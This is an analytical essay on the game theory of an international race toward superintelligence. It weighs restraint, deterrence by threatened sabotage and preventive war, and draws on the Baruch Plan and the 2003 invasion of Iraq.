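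Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their pace at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm's AI is ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, a permanent race is not stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. In between, both racing and restraint are stable. For example, suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and each unit of progress multiplies a firm's own profits by $e^2$ and divides its rival's by $e$. Both racing and restraint are then stable when the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

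When restraint holds, the leader may stop and wait while the follower catches up at full speed. No payment is involved, and the follower always keeps its ability to respond. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new systems for a while before releasing them, because one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may survive only if the delay before release is short.

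In all of these models, restraint can be stable if the shared danger is high enough and both sides can still choose restraint. Even in the RAND model from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where the two sides sabotage each other, cooperation is possible once the model includes the accumulating dangers of misuse, accidents and the spread of the technology. But these results depend on each side seeing the danger, and none of the models predicts that a particular government will.

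### Winning and staying close

Much of the case for racing is a case for not falling too far behind. In the example where second place is worth 40, trying to win has a worst-case value of about 26. A smaller programme that did not try to win, but kept the follower close enough to be sure of its 40, with at most a 0.05 chance of losing control, would have a worst-case value of (0.95 × 40) − (0.05 × 100) = 33. With these numbers, the smaller programme is better than trying to win as long as its chance of losing control is below about 0.1. A follower that distrusts the leader may therefore have good reason to keep its laboratories open but no reason to race. It could also keep some capability as part of a settlement.

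Racing protects a state that loses the race only if second place is worth having. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI improves gradually, its benefits will probably spread across borders and a state won't need to be at the forefront to remain competitive. If a sudden leap gives the winner everything, a close second may be no better off than a distant one. In that case only winning would help, but AI is also hardest to control when it improves in a sudden leap.

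Staying close to the leader may not require matching its best AI system. *Please don't win the AI race* gives the example of the Soviet Union, whose nuclear weapons kept it safe however far it fell behind, but warns that a superintelligence could remove that protection. Fearon's proposed countermeasures suggest that a follower could keep its deterrent working with much less capability than it would need to win the race.

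The leader may not be able to tell a rival's superintelligence project from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman think the two would be easy to distinguish, but this looks optimistic when companies build their most capable systems for general use. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warn that American talk of a race could lead it to try. The evidence is mixed. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", while the Communist Party's theoretical journal warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Days later, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, with few details.

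Chinese suspicion of American proposals is a further obstacle. In September, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, the Speaker of the House of Representatives replied that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Qi's report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), quoted Chinese experts who saw both positions as ways to contain China. A government that takes this view will probably treat a request to hold back as a tactic in the race, even if it comes with a promise to share the benefits.

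## Whether sabotage or attack protects against a broken promise

A follower that distrusts the leader and has little chance of winning a race might try to stop the leader's AI programme instead. Most researchers who take this idea seriously are interested in threatening an attack, which might persuade the leader to slow down, and don't recommend carrying one out. But a threat works only if the leader believes it, so its value depends partly on what an attack would achieve.

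### Sabotage, limited strikes and general war

Covert sabotage secretly disrupts the leader's AI work, so that the leader can't be sure who was responsible. A limited strike is an open military attack on AI facilities only. In a general war, the two sides also fight each other's armed forces and may try to bring down each other's governments.

The earlier example used one number, $w$, for the value of a failed attack, but failure in a general war could leave the follower far worse off than failed sabotage. The table keeps the assumption that success leaves the follower at 40. It shows how sure of success the follower must be for attacking to be as good as racing, which is worth 30.

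| Kind of attack | What failure might bring | Assumed value of failure ($w$) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | The leader suspects the follower and ends all cooperation | 20 | 50 per cent |
| Limited strike | The leader retaliates and later subordinates the follower | 0 | 75 per cent |
| General war | Nuclear destruction | −100 | 93 per cent |

The percentages come from $(30-w)/(40-w)$, and each refers to the lowest chance of success that the follower can't rule out. Even if the leader were certain to subordinate the follower, general war would be better than submitting only if the war had more than a 71 per cent chance of success. Fearon's argument about deterrence works against the follower here, because nuclear weapons also protect a leader that has them.

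An attack may escalate beyond what the attacker intended. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that AI facilities are closely tied to economic and military power, so the leader may see an attack on them as more aggressive than the follower intended. In the example, covert sabotage with an even chance of success is worth 30, but only 17 if there is also a 10 per cent chance that it leads to nuclear destruction. Under pure maximin, any such chance, however small, makes covert sabotage as bad as general war.

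### The case for threatening sabotage

The best-known argument for making the threat is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating reply. However, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state that threatens sabotage intends to act before its rival finishes the project. The threat can therefore work even if the rival would never find out who sabotaged it.

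The argument starts from the possibility that superintelligence would give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Other states would see this coming and could sabotage the project, because the most advanced AI currently depends on large, conspicuous facilities that are hard to protect. A state that expects sabotage gains less by racing, so it has a reason to go more slowly and let others see what it is doing.

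In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write, "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them," where ASI means artificial superintelligence. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. This is the most serious form of the follower's doubt, because the promise concerns its survival and not just its income. The argument doesn't depend entirely on distrust, because a well-meaning leader could still lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think that even the leader's allies would have good reason to worry.

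They intend the threat to deter dangerous projects, and hope nobody has to carry it out. They want governments to discuss which kinds of AI development would provoke sabotage, to start with mild responses that leave time for talks, and to set up inspections. The standoff would have to last only some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement they could verify.

Hendrycks and Khoja also regard the threat as self-defence, because they consider the state seeking total dominance to be the aggressor. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat "unilateral and coercive". A leader may build superintelligence without planning to attack anyone, so sabotaging its work would usually be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

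A lasting ability to disrupt the leader's AI would appeal to a follower with a promised share because it would keep the leader vulnerable. That is the kind of leverage that kept some payments going in the earlier example. But the ability might not last. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. The threat of sabotage may therefore stop working once the leader is dominant, which is when the follower most needs leverage. This makes the threat better suited to keeping a leader from becoming dominant than to making a dominant leader pay.

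### Whether the threat would work

Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would deter a determined leader, because the leader would be about as badly off giving up its AI programme as losing it to an attack. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, giving up is worth 0, and an attack would have an 80 per cent chance of success. If a successful attack did no damage beyond ending the programme, carrying on would be worth 20, so the leader would carry on. To deter it, a successful attack would have to do at least 25 units of further damage, or the follower would have to offer something worth at least 20 for stopping. Concessions from the follower can therefore make the threat more effective.

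Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the leader carries on. A leader that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. It may also choose safer methods if its rivals say that the most dangerous ones would provoke them. If the leader ignores repeated warnings and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

It is also hard to decide when to attack. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, but a leader could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line where AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. Delaney considers even that line fuzzy, since AI could take over research gradually. But deterrence doesn't always need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response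 to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

To enforce even a vague line, the follower must know roughly how far the leader has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the easiest things to observe (chips, computing power and data centres) may be poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than American competitors' models, partly because of better algorithms. A follower could see chips bought for ordinary cloud computing and wrongly conclude that a bid for superintelligence had begun, or it could miss a real bid that relied on a new algorithm. The leader would also have good reason to hide its progress and spread false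 information about it.

The follower may also have little time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections have automated AI research taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If it took days, the follower might have to attack on the first suspicion or not at all.

Critics and defenders also disagree about how much an attacker would have to destroy. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a few very large projects, which would be much easier to disrupt. Their view is more plausible while the most advanced work remains concentrated in a few places, but the threat of attack gives the leader a reason to spread it out.

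An attack would also face political obstacles. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Iran weakened that norm in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and an unprovoked strike on a rival's AI research would be a much larger step.

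Mazarr thinks that superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will give one country an absolute advantage or its rival a reason to strike. He thinks Chinese experts mostly see AI as a gradual competition too. That could be changing, given the Communist Party journal's recent warning about an intelligence explosion.

Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the sequence, with the United States as the leader. There was about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the standoff works as its advocates expect. The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks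 effectively and the United States doesn't back down, which could lead to a much wider war.

### When the rival chooses to become stronger

In the models of Fearon and Powell, power shifts regardless of what either state does. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro instead model a state that has to invest to become stronger and a rival that can attack before the investment pays off. In their model, there is no preventive war if the rival can see the investment.

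Suppose the leader can make a final push for superintelligence. The leader spends 40 on the push and gets 100 if nobody interferes, in which case the follower loses 100. The follower can always stop a push by striking, but loses 20 if it does. For simplicity, assume the leader loses only the 40 it spent if the follower strikes. If the follower can see a push, it will strike, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. The leader knows this and doesn't push, so the follower never has to strike. If the follower would lose 120 by striking, it would put up with the push. There is no war in either case, however large and sudden the shift in power would be.

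This changes if the follower can't tell whether the leader is pushing. If the follower never struck, the leader would push. If it always struck, the leader would never push, and the follower would have no reason to strike. Neither policy is stable, so both sides have to be unpredictable. The leader pushes 20 per cent of the time, which makes the follower's expected loss from waiting equal to its loss from striking. The follower strikes 60 per cent of the time, which leaves the leader just enough chance of success to make up for what it loses by pushing. Four out of five strikes therefore happen when the leader isn't pushing.

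The next table shows what happens if the follower has some chance of catching the leader breaking its promise, assuming no false alarms.

| Chance of detecting a push | How often the leader pushes | How often the follower strikes | Share of strikes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 per cent | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 26 per cent | 47 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 70 per cent | Never | Never | None |

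Imperfect monitoring can keep the peace. With a 70 per cent chance of detection, a push would succeed at most 30 per cent of the time and bring the leader no more than 30 on average, less than the 40 it costs. But many mistaken strikes would come after the follower had seen nothing suspicious, because it could not rule out that the leader had hidden its work well. Debs and Monteiro's main example of a mistaken preventive war is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

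The more the follower fears domination, the more common mistaken strikes become. In the example based on Patell and Guest's formula, domination is 20 times as bad for the follower as a strike. If the follower also had no way of detecting a push, 95 per cent of strikes would be mistaken.

Under maxmin expected utility, the follower also needs less evidence of a push to justify a strike. Suppose that, as before, it would lose 20 by striking, and that it thinks the chance of a push is between 5 and 30 per cent, with a best estimate of 10. If it used its best estimate, it would wait, because it would expect to lose only 10 by waiting. Under maxmin expected utility, it uses the 30 per cent figure, expects to lose 30 by waiting, and strikes. Ambiguity favours the attack here only because this strike, unlike the earlier one, is certain to work.

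The argument also assumes that the leader can choose not to push for superintelligence. A government could probably refuse to fund a military superintelligence project, but it might be unable or unwilling to stop companies from improving their AI for commercial reasons. If commercial competition could produce superintelligence, the situation would be closer to Fearon's model, in which a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know exactly what is happening.

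### What a successful strike buys

A successful strike would probably only delay the danger, rather than remove it for good as assumed so far. Wildeford and Delaney note that the leader could rebuild its data centres or move its work to other facilities. It would also keep most of its scientists and what they had learned.

The value of a delay depends on what the follower can do with it. Suppose the follower uses it to race, and that a failed strike means subordination. Let $s$ be the lowest chance that the strike succeeds, $p$ the follower's lowest chance of winning the race if it doesn't strike, and $p'$ its lowest chance of winning after a successful strike. Striking first has a worst-case value of $100sp'$, and racing at once has a worst-case value of $100p$. Striking first is therefore better only if

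$$p'>\frac{p}{s}.$$

If the strike has an even chance of success, it has to raise the follower's chance of winning the race from 0.3 to over 0.6. If the strike has an 80 per cent chance of success, an increase to just over 0.375 is enough.

A six-month delay could let a follower that was six months behind catch up with the leader, but it would do little for one that was three years behind. Wildeford and Delaney placed China roughly six months behind in 2025, but they also took such a narrow gap as a reason to doubt that either country would gain a decisive advantage. One reader who defended the sabotage framework replied that an intelligence explosion could turn even a short lag into a large gap in ability. The case for a strike is therefore strongest when the follower is close behind a leader that is about to pull away. But the follower would have to recognise that moment, and the critics'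 doubts about intelligence gathering apply fully to that task.

A follower could strike again whenever the leader recovered. If each strike bought six months, holding the leader back for five years would take ten strikes. If each strike carried an independent 10 per cent risk of general war, the risk of war across all ten would be about 65 per cent.

An attack would also make any later settlement harder. The leader's voters would be less willing to share wealth with a country that had just attacked them, and its generals would warn that the payments could finance the next attack. If the lowest chance that the leader keeps its promise fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the worst-case value of settling would fall from 36 to 18. But an attack might also convince the leader that it can't become dominant without a war. Delaney suggests that a country worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits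 on its own AI, which would make it easier for the leader to agree to a mutual slowdown.

The leader would almost certainly protect its programme better after an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, already recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better protection made covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would become much less stable. A leader that moved its work into hidden facilities would also be harder to watch, which in Debs and Monteiro's model can make mistaken strikes more likely.

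### When the leader strikes first

Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war and applied them to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They assumed that rapid progress would continue and asked how governments would respond. After considering three scenarios, they concluded that war was unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on such AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they reached the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

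If they are right, the leader is more likely than the follower to attack. That makes sense, because a state with a monopoly on advanced AI would know what the monopoly was worth and might already have better weapons. A follower would have to attack a stronger opponent to prevent a monopoly that might never arise or might not matter.

Their conclusion also weakens one defence of threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards attacking even if nobody adopted their proposals, so critics shouldn't blame the proposals for the danger. They add that a country with weak domestic AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. But if most governments would otherwise stay out of a war, preparing to attack could create danger as well as manage it.

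The low estimate may not last if leaders come to believe that AI will decide who rules the world. Karl Mueller argues, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are correct. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government that believed otherwise could still attack. Drawing on Burdette and Demelash's research, Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that telling governments how powerful AI could become might make war more likely, but that keeping this from them seems indefensible.

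The leader can also make the follower's worst-case argument. Under a settlement, the follower promises to hold back, but the leader can't be sure that the follower isn't secretly continuing its research. In the worst case, the follower overtakes the leader and takes revenge. A follower that keeps some laboratories open as insurance against a broken promise therefore gives the leader a reason to attack them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might threaten a Chinese project with sabotage, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to an American one.

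The two fears can reinforce each other. According to AI Frontiers, a government that thinks it is close to superintelligence may attack first because it expects its rival to attack. The rival can anticipate this, which gives it another reason to hurry. The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

A small suspicion can grow a great deal in this way. Suppose that each government would lose 50 if its rival struck first. If it struck first itself, it would lose between 0 and 60, with every value equally likely. Each government knows how much it would lose by striking first, but not how much its rival would. Each also has a 10 per cent chance of being determined to attack whatever happens. Otherwise, it strikes only if it would lose less by striking than it expects to lose by waiting.

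If each government considered only the determined attackers, it would expect to lose 5 by waiting, so it would strike if it would lose less by striking. Its rival's chance of being attacked then rises from 10 to 17.5 per cent, which gives the rival more reason to strike first, and so on until the chance settles at 40 per cent. In three-quarters of the cases where a government decides to strike, it does so only because it fears its rival.

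Worst-case reasoning makes the spiral worse. Suppose neither government can rule out a 20 per cent chance that its rival is determined to attack, although the true figure is still 10 per cent. If both use maxmin expected utility and each knows that the other does, the chance that either decides to strike rises from 40 to 55 per cent.

The spiral wouldn't start if both governments knew that an attacker would lose at least 20 by striking first. Even on the more pessimistic estimate, a government would expect to lose only 10 by waiting, so only a determined attacker would strike. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and defend its AI facilities and preserve its ability to retaliate, which would make a first strike less useful and more harmful to the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation, and prefer to keep each side's projects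 visible and vulnerable. Vulnerable projects are easier to stop if one side makes a bid for dominance, but they also make a first strike more tempting.

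## Earlier uses of worst-case reasoning to justify preventive war

Governments have faced similar choices over other weapons. In 1946 the United States offered the Soviet Union a settlement on atomic energy, and some people in the West wanted to use force if necessary before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. In 2003 the American and British governments invaded Iraq and defended the decision by pointing to what might have happened if they had waited.

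### The Baruch Plan

The United States ended the Second World War as the only country with atomic bombs. Many people expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines, which a simple ban would have prevented. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes several plans for sharing those benefits under international control.

The most detailed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the State Department received in March 1946. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium supply and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still build power stations, using fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness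 and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in the United Nations talks, made the terms much harsher. Williams (2005) quotes his speech of 14 June 1946, in which he offered delegates "a choice between the quick and the dead" ("quick" meaning living). Under the Baruch Plan, violators would face swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process and would give them up only at the end.

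The United States could therefore have learned a great deal about the Soviet programme and then walked away, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, raised this objection at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union could bargain only with the secrecy of its research and its uranium deposits, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. A forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American disarmament that was to follow a "pinky promise".

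Soviet officials also had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for a preventive attack. Under their counterproposal, every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm first, with almost no assurance about what the Soviet Union would do next. Much of the argument was about the veto, which hardly mattered because no vote in the United Nations could make a great power keep its word without a war.

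The earlier formula for the break-even probability helps to explain the Soviet position. Suppose that a kept American promise was worth 90 to the Soviet Union, a Soviet bomb 85, and a broken promise or a failed attempt to build a bomb 0. If Soviet leaders thought they had at least a 90 per cent chance of building a bomb, racing had a worst-case value of 76.5. They should have accepted the plan only if they were at least 85 per cent sure that the United States would disarm. The threshold is high because even a smaller Soviet arsenal would have deterred an attack.

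A better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Historians believe Stalin was committed to building a bomb from August 1945 and would not have accepted foreign inspectors. By mid-1946 the American government had also given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

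### Calls to attack while the monopoly lasted

Meanwhile, the argument for preventive war came from the United States, which led in atomic weapons. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening the Soviet Union with atomic attacks on its atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Such a threat might have forced the Soviet Union to sign, but it would have made the American promise to disarm later even harder to believe.

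The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. One person who heard him speak remembered him going further and calling for a nuclear attack. The listener recalled Russell arguing that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb and that, judging by history, the two superpowers would fight sooner or later. In this account, the United States had to attack before it was too late because that later war would be far worse than either world war. Zaidi and Dafoe mention only a threat in their own description of Russell's plan.

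The prediction was wrong, since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having fought a major war against the United States. This doesn't prove that the danger was small, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in war. The argument also didn't need war to be certain. Suppose that a war in 1948 would have killed a tenth as many people as a later one. If attacking removed the danger for good, it would have saved lives on average as long as the later war was otherwise more than 10 per cent likely. If attacking only halved the chance of a later war, that chance would have had to be above 20 per cent to begin with.

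There was little reason to think that an early war would kill few people or settle the conflict for good. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even limited strikes would probably have led to a general war, in which Soviet forces would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year and millions of Soviet people would have died.

The American public was also tired of war, and many officials hoped to contain the Soviet Union through alliances and economic aid. Others were overconfident about the American atomic monopoly, which one war plan assumed would probably last until 1956. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that better information about Soviet progress could have triggered a war. In Debs and Monteiro's model of mistaken preventive wars, by contrast, good information keeps the peace by deterring states from building weapons. Stalin doesn't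 seem to have feared American bombs enough to be deterred in this way.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

The phrase "one percent doctrine" comes from the title of a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind. Suskind reports that in November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney was discussing intelligence that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind presents the remark as a guide to the Bush administration's wider policy, though it was not about Iraq.

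The doctrine is more extreme than maxmin expected utility, which treats a 1 per cent chance as 1 per cent unless the evidence also allows a higher figure. It is closer to pure maximin, but maximin involves comparing the worst outcomes of every option, including war, while Cheney's remark covers only the danger of doing too little. A government that also treated a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous war as certain would have no obvious reason to fight.

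Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, compare American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the precautionary principle in environmental law. In its basic form, the principle holds that a lack of proof is no excuse for failing to act against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger versions shift the burden of proof from regulators to sellers, who must prove that a chemical is safe before they can sell it.

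The American and British governments shifted the burden of proof in the same way before the invasion of Iraq. A country that strikes first in self-defence normally has to show that its enemy is about to attack. The two governments argued instead that Saddam Hussein had to show that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

Proving a negative to someone who expects deception is very hard. Iraq's accusers would have suspected it of hiding more weapons of mass destruction if it had handed some over, and they could call it stonewalling if Iraq denied having any. When inspectors returned in 2002 and found none, American intelligence agencies were unconvinced. The chief United Nations inspector, Hans Blix, later complained that the Bush administration had treated weapons that were "unaccounted for" as weapons that existed. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that soon after the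 Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had destroyed essentially all of its capacity to make them.

A burden of proof that nobody can meet has the same effect as setting $q_{\min}$ to zero. The suspected state can't raise $q_{\min}$ by behaving well, so evidence no longer affects the decision. A follower could easily treat an AI leader this way, since no leader can prove that it has no secret project or that its future governments will keep their word.

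The people who supply the estimates may also have reasons to make them pessimistic. Stern and Wiener cite Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, who wrote that intelligence analysts exaggerate threats to protect themselves. They are treated as heroes if a warning proves right, and people are too relieved to blame them if it proves wrong. American agencies had underestimated several foreign weapons programmes, including Iraq's in 1991, and had just failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September, so they had good reason to fear missing another threat.

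Politicians have a similar incentive. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Runciman (2004) examines a speech in which Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, defended the war. Blair asked how forgiving people would be if a government ignored a warning that turned out to be right. The worst case here is partly that the government loses office, which is a much weaker reason for war than a country losing its independence.

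### Counting the dangers of acting

Blair conceded that sensible people could think Saddam Hussein posed no immediate threat, but argued that the consequences would be worse if they were wrong than if Blair was wrong. Runciman, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, replies that precaution can justify either side of such a dispute. One person can warn of the risk of leaving Saddam in power and another of the risk of invading, and both can claim to be cautious.

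As a remedy, Stern and Wiener propose weighing the reduction in the danger a government wants to prevent, plus any side benefits, against the direct costs of its action and the new dangers it creates. In their example, a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that would kill 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. A threat of that size could justify expensive precautions, and they would give it extra weight because a single mass killing is especially horrifying.

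They cite a study that estimated about 32,000 deaths in the first two to three years of the war. If the war had completely removed the threat in their illustration, it would have taken more than six years to save as many lives as were lost. If it had also raised the yearly chance of an equally deadly attack by some other group by half a percentage point, that would have taken nearly 13 years. With an increase of a full point, the war would never have made up for the deaths. The one percent doctrine, though, would treat the threat as 500,000 certain deaths, which would make almost any war look worthwhile.

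The war in Iraq created plausible new dangers. Stern and Wiener warn that the occupation could help terrorists recruit, tie down American forces and encourage Iran and North Korea to speed up their nuclear programmes. The war could also have spread the weapons it was meant to destroy, because officials or thieves might have taken them in the confusion. This risk would have been greatest if the American government had been right about Iraq's arsenal. An attack on an AI company could similarly spread its models if staff fled with copies, and more advanced models could do more harm.

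Proving a threat real is therefore not enough to justify an attack, since the attack may still make matters worse. But a government doesn't have to be certain of a threat before acting on it. Stern and Wiener accept that even a low probability of Iraqi weapons might have justified war if its costs and side effects had been small enough. They doubt that anyone in government made the comparison carefully. A forecast published before the war estimated that it would cause 35,000 deaths over 30 years, close to the number that the later study counted in the first two to three years.

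Runciman thinks the best argument for invading Iraq was also a comparison of risks. Nobody could know whether al-Qaeda was more likely to get a nuclear weapon from Iraq, Pakistan or North Korea, but a war with Iraq was clearly less dangerous than one with either of the others. It was also less dangerous than a war with Iraq five or ten years later, if Saddam Hussein grew stronger. Runciman adds that Blair couldn't make this argument in public, because there was so little sign that the government had planned for the aftermath.

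### Whether waiting is safer

Quiggin gives a reason to treat ignorance about war differently from ignorance about waiting. Any estimate of how a plan will turn out leaves out possibilities that nobody thought of. Surprises are usually unpleasant, so the estimate tends to be too optimistic, and the error grows when people understand the situation poorly, as they do in war especially. The consequences of waiting a few months are much easier to describe, since the threat will either grow or fade. If it grows, the war will have to be fought on worse terms.

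Waiting also keeps options open. A commenter on Quiggin's post pointed out that a government can easily start a war later but can't undo one it has started. In March 2003 the alternative to invasion was to let Blix's inspectors finish. Quiggin finds the reasons for not waiting trivial in retrospect. Officials said, for instance, that troops could not invade in the summer heat and should not have to wait in Kuwait until the autumn.

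The best reply, also in the comments on Quiggin's post, is that which option seems poorly understood depends on who describes the choice. Quiggin saw invading Iraq as the poorly understood option and waiting as the familiar one. A supporter of the war could say that armies had invaded and occupied countries many times, while nobody knew what would happen if Saddam Hussein continued to seek weapons of mass destruction. On that description, Quiggin's principle favours the invasion.

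Quiggin answered that the supporter had described the wrong alternative, because nobody was proposing to leave Saddam Hussein alone in March 2003. Inspectors were in the country, aircraft were flying over it, and investigators could have interviewed Iraqi scientists abroad. This is a good answer for Iraq because those measures let the United States learn more while it waited, but the same answer would not help much if waiting brought no new information.

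Another commenter pointed out that North Korea had built nuclear weapons while other governments waited. Waiting can remove options too, and this objection is strongest if an AI leader may gain a permanent advantage. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a follower would lose 20 by striking and 100 if the leader dominated it, and that a strike always works while the leader is still vulnerable. If the follower waits a year, it will learn whether the leader intends to dominate it, but by then a strike may be impossible. The table shows the follower's expected loss from waiting.

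| Chance that a strike is impossible after a year | Leader 10 per cent likely to seek domination | Leader 30 per cent likely to seek domination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 50 per cent | 6 | 18 |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 30 |

Striking at once would mean a loss of 20, so waiting is better in every case but one. With a 30 per cent chance that the leader seeks domination, the follower should strike now only if the opportunity is more than about 58 per cent likely to disappear. But a follower that uses maxmin expected utility and can't rule out the figures in the bottom right-hand corner would strike.

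The example also makes waiting look more useful than it may be, because a leader planning domination could hide its intentions until it was safe to reveal them. The follower might learn more from a year of evidence about the leader's technology than from evidence about its intentions.

### How AI differs from atomic bombs and Iraq

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI. Governments controlled early atomic research, while private companies do most AI development. Nuclear tests and missile deployments are easier to detect than AI development. The military value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can be sure of retaliating, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point where AI's value would level off.

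The Soviet Union became secure even though it tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If extra AI capability keeps bringing extra power, a follower that far behind may never become secure, so both a broken promise and second place in a race would be more dangerous. The order in which the two sides make concessions matters at least as much as it did in 1946. A follower that has to reveal its laboratories or give up its chips before the leader gives up anything is in much the same position as the Soviet Union under the Baruch Plan.

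The main dispute over Iraq was whether certain weapons existed, which inspectors could in principle settle. No inspection can show what an AI leader will do years from now, so the follower's doubt is more reasonable than the doubt about Iraq was.

The invasion of Iraq should have been a relatively easy preventive war, because the attackers were vastly stronger and Iraq could not strike back at their cities. Quiggin argues that a government should use war as an instrument of policy only if it has clear aims, a plan for getting out, and overwhelming superiority in every phase, including any occupation. A follower attacking an AI leader would usually be the weaker side, and the leader might have nuclear weapons.

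### Killing people for what their state has not yet done

Even a preventive war that succeeded could be unjust. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan starts from the common view that preventive war is acceptable if there is compelling evidence of a future unjust attack, defence is possible now but would be much harder later, and peaceful methods have failed. On this view, an imminent attack matters only because it is strong evidence that harm is coming, and other evidence could in principle be just as strong.

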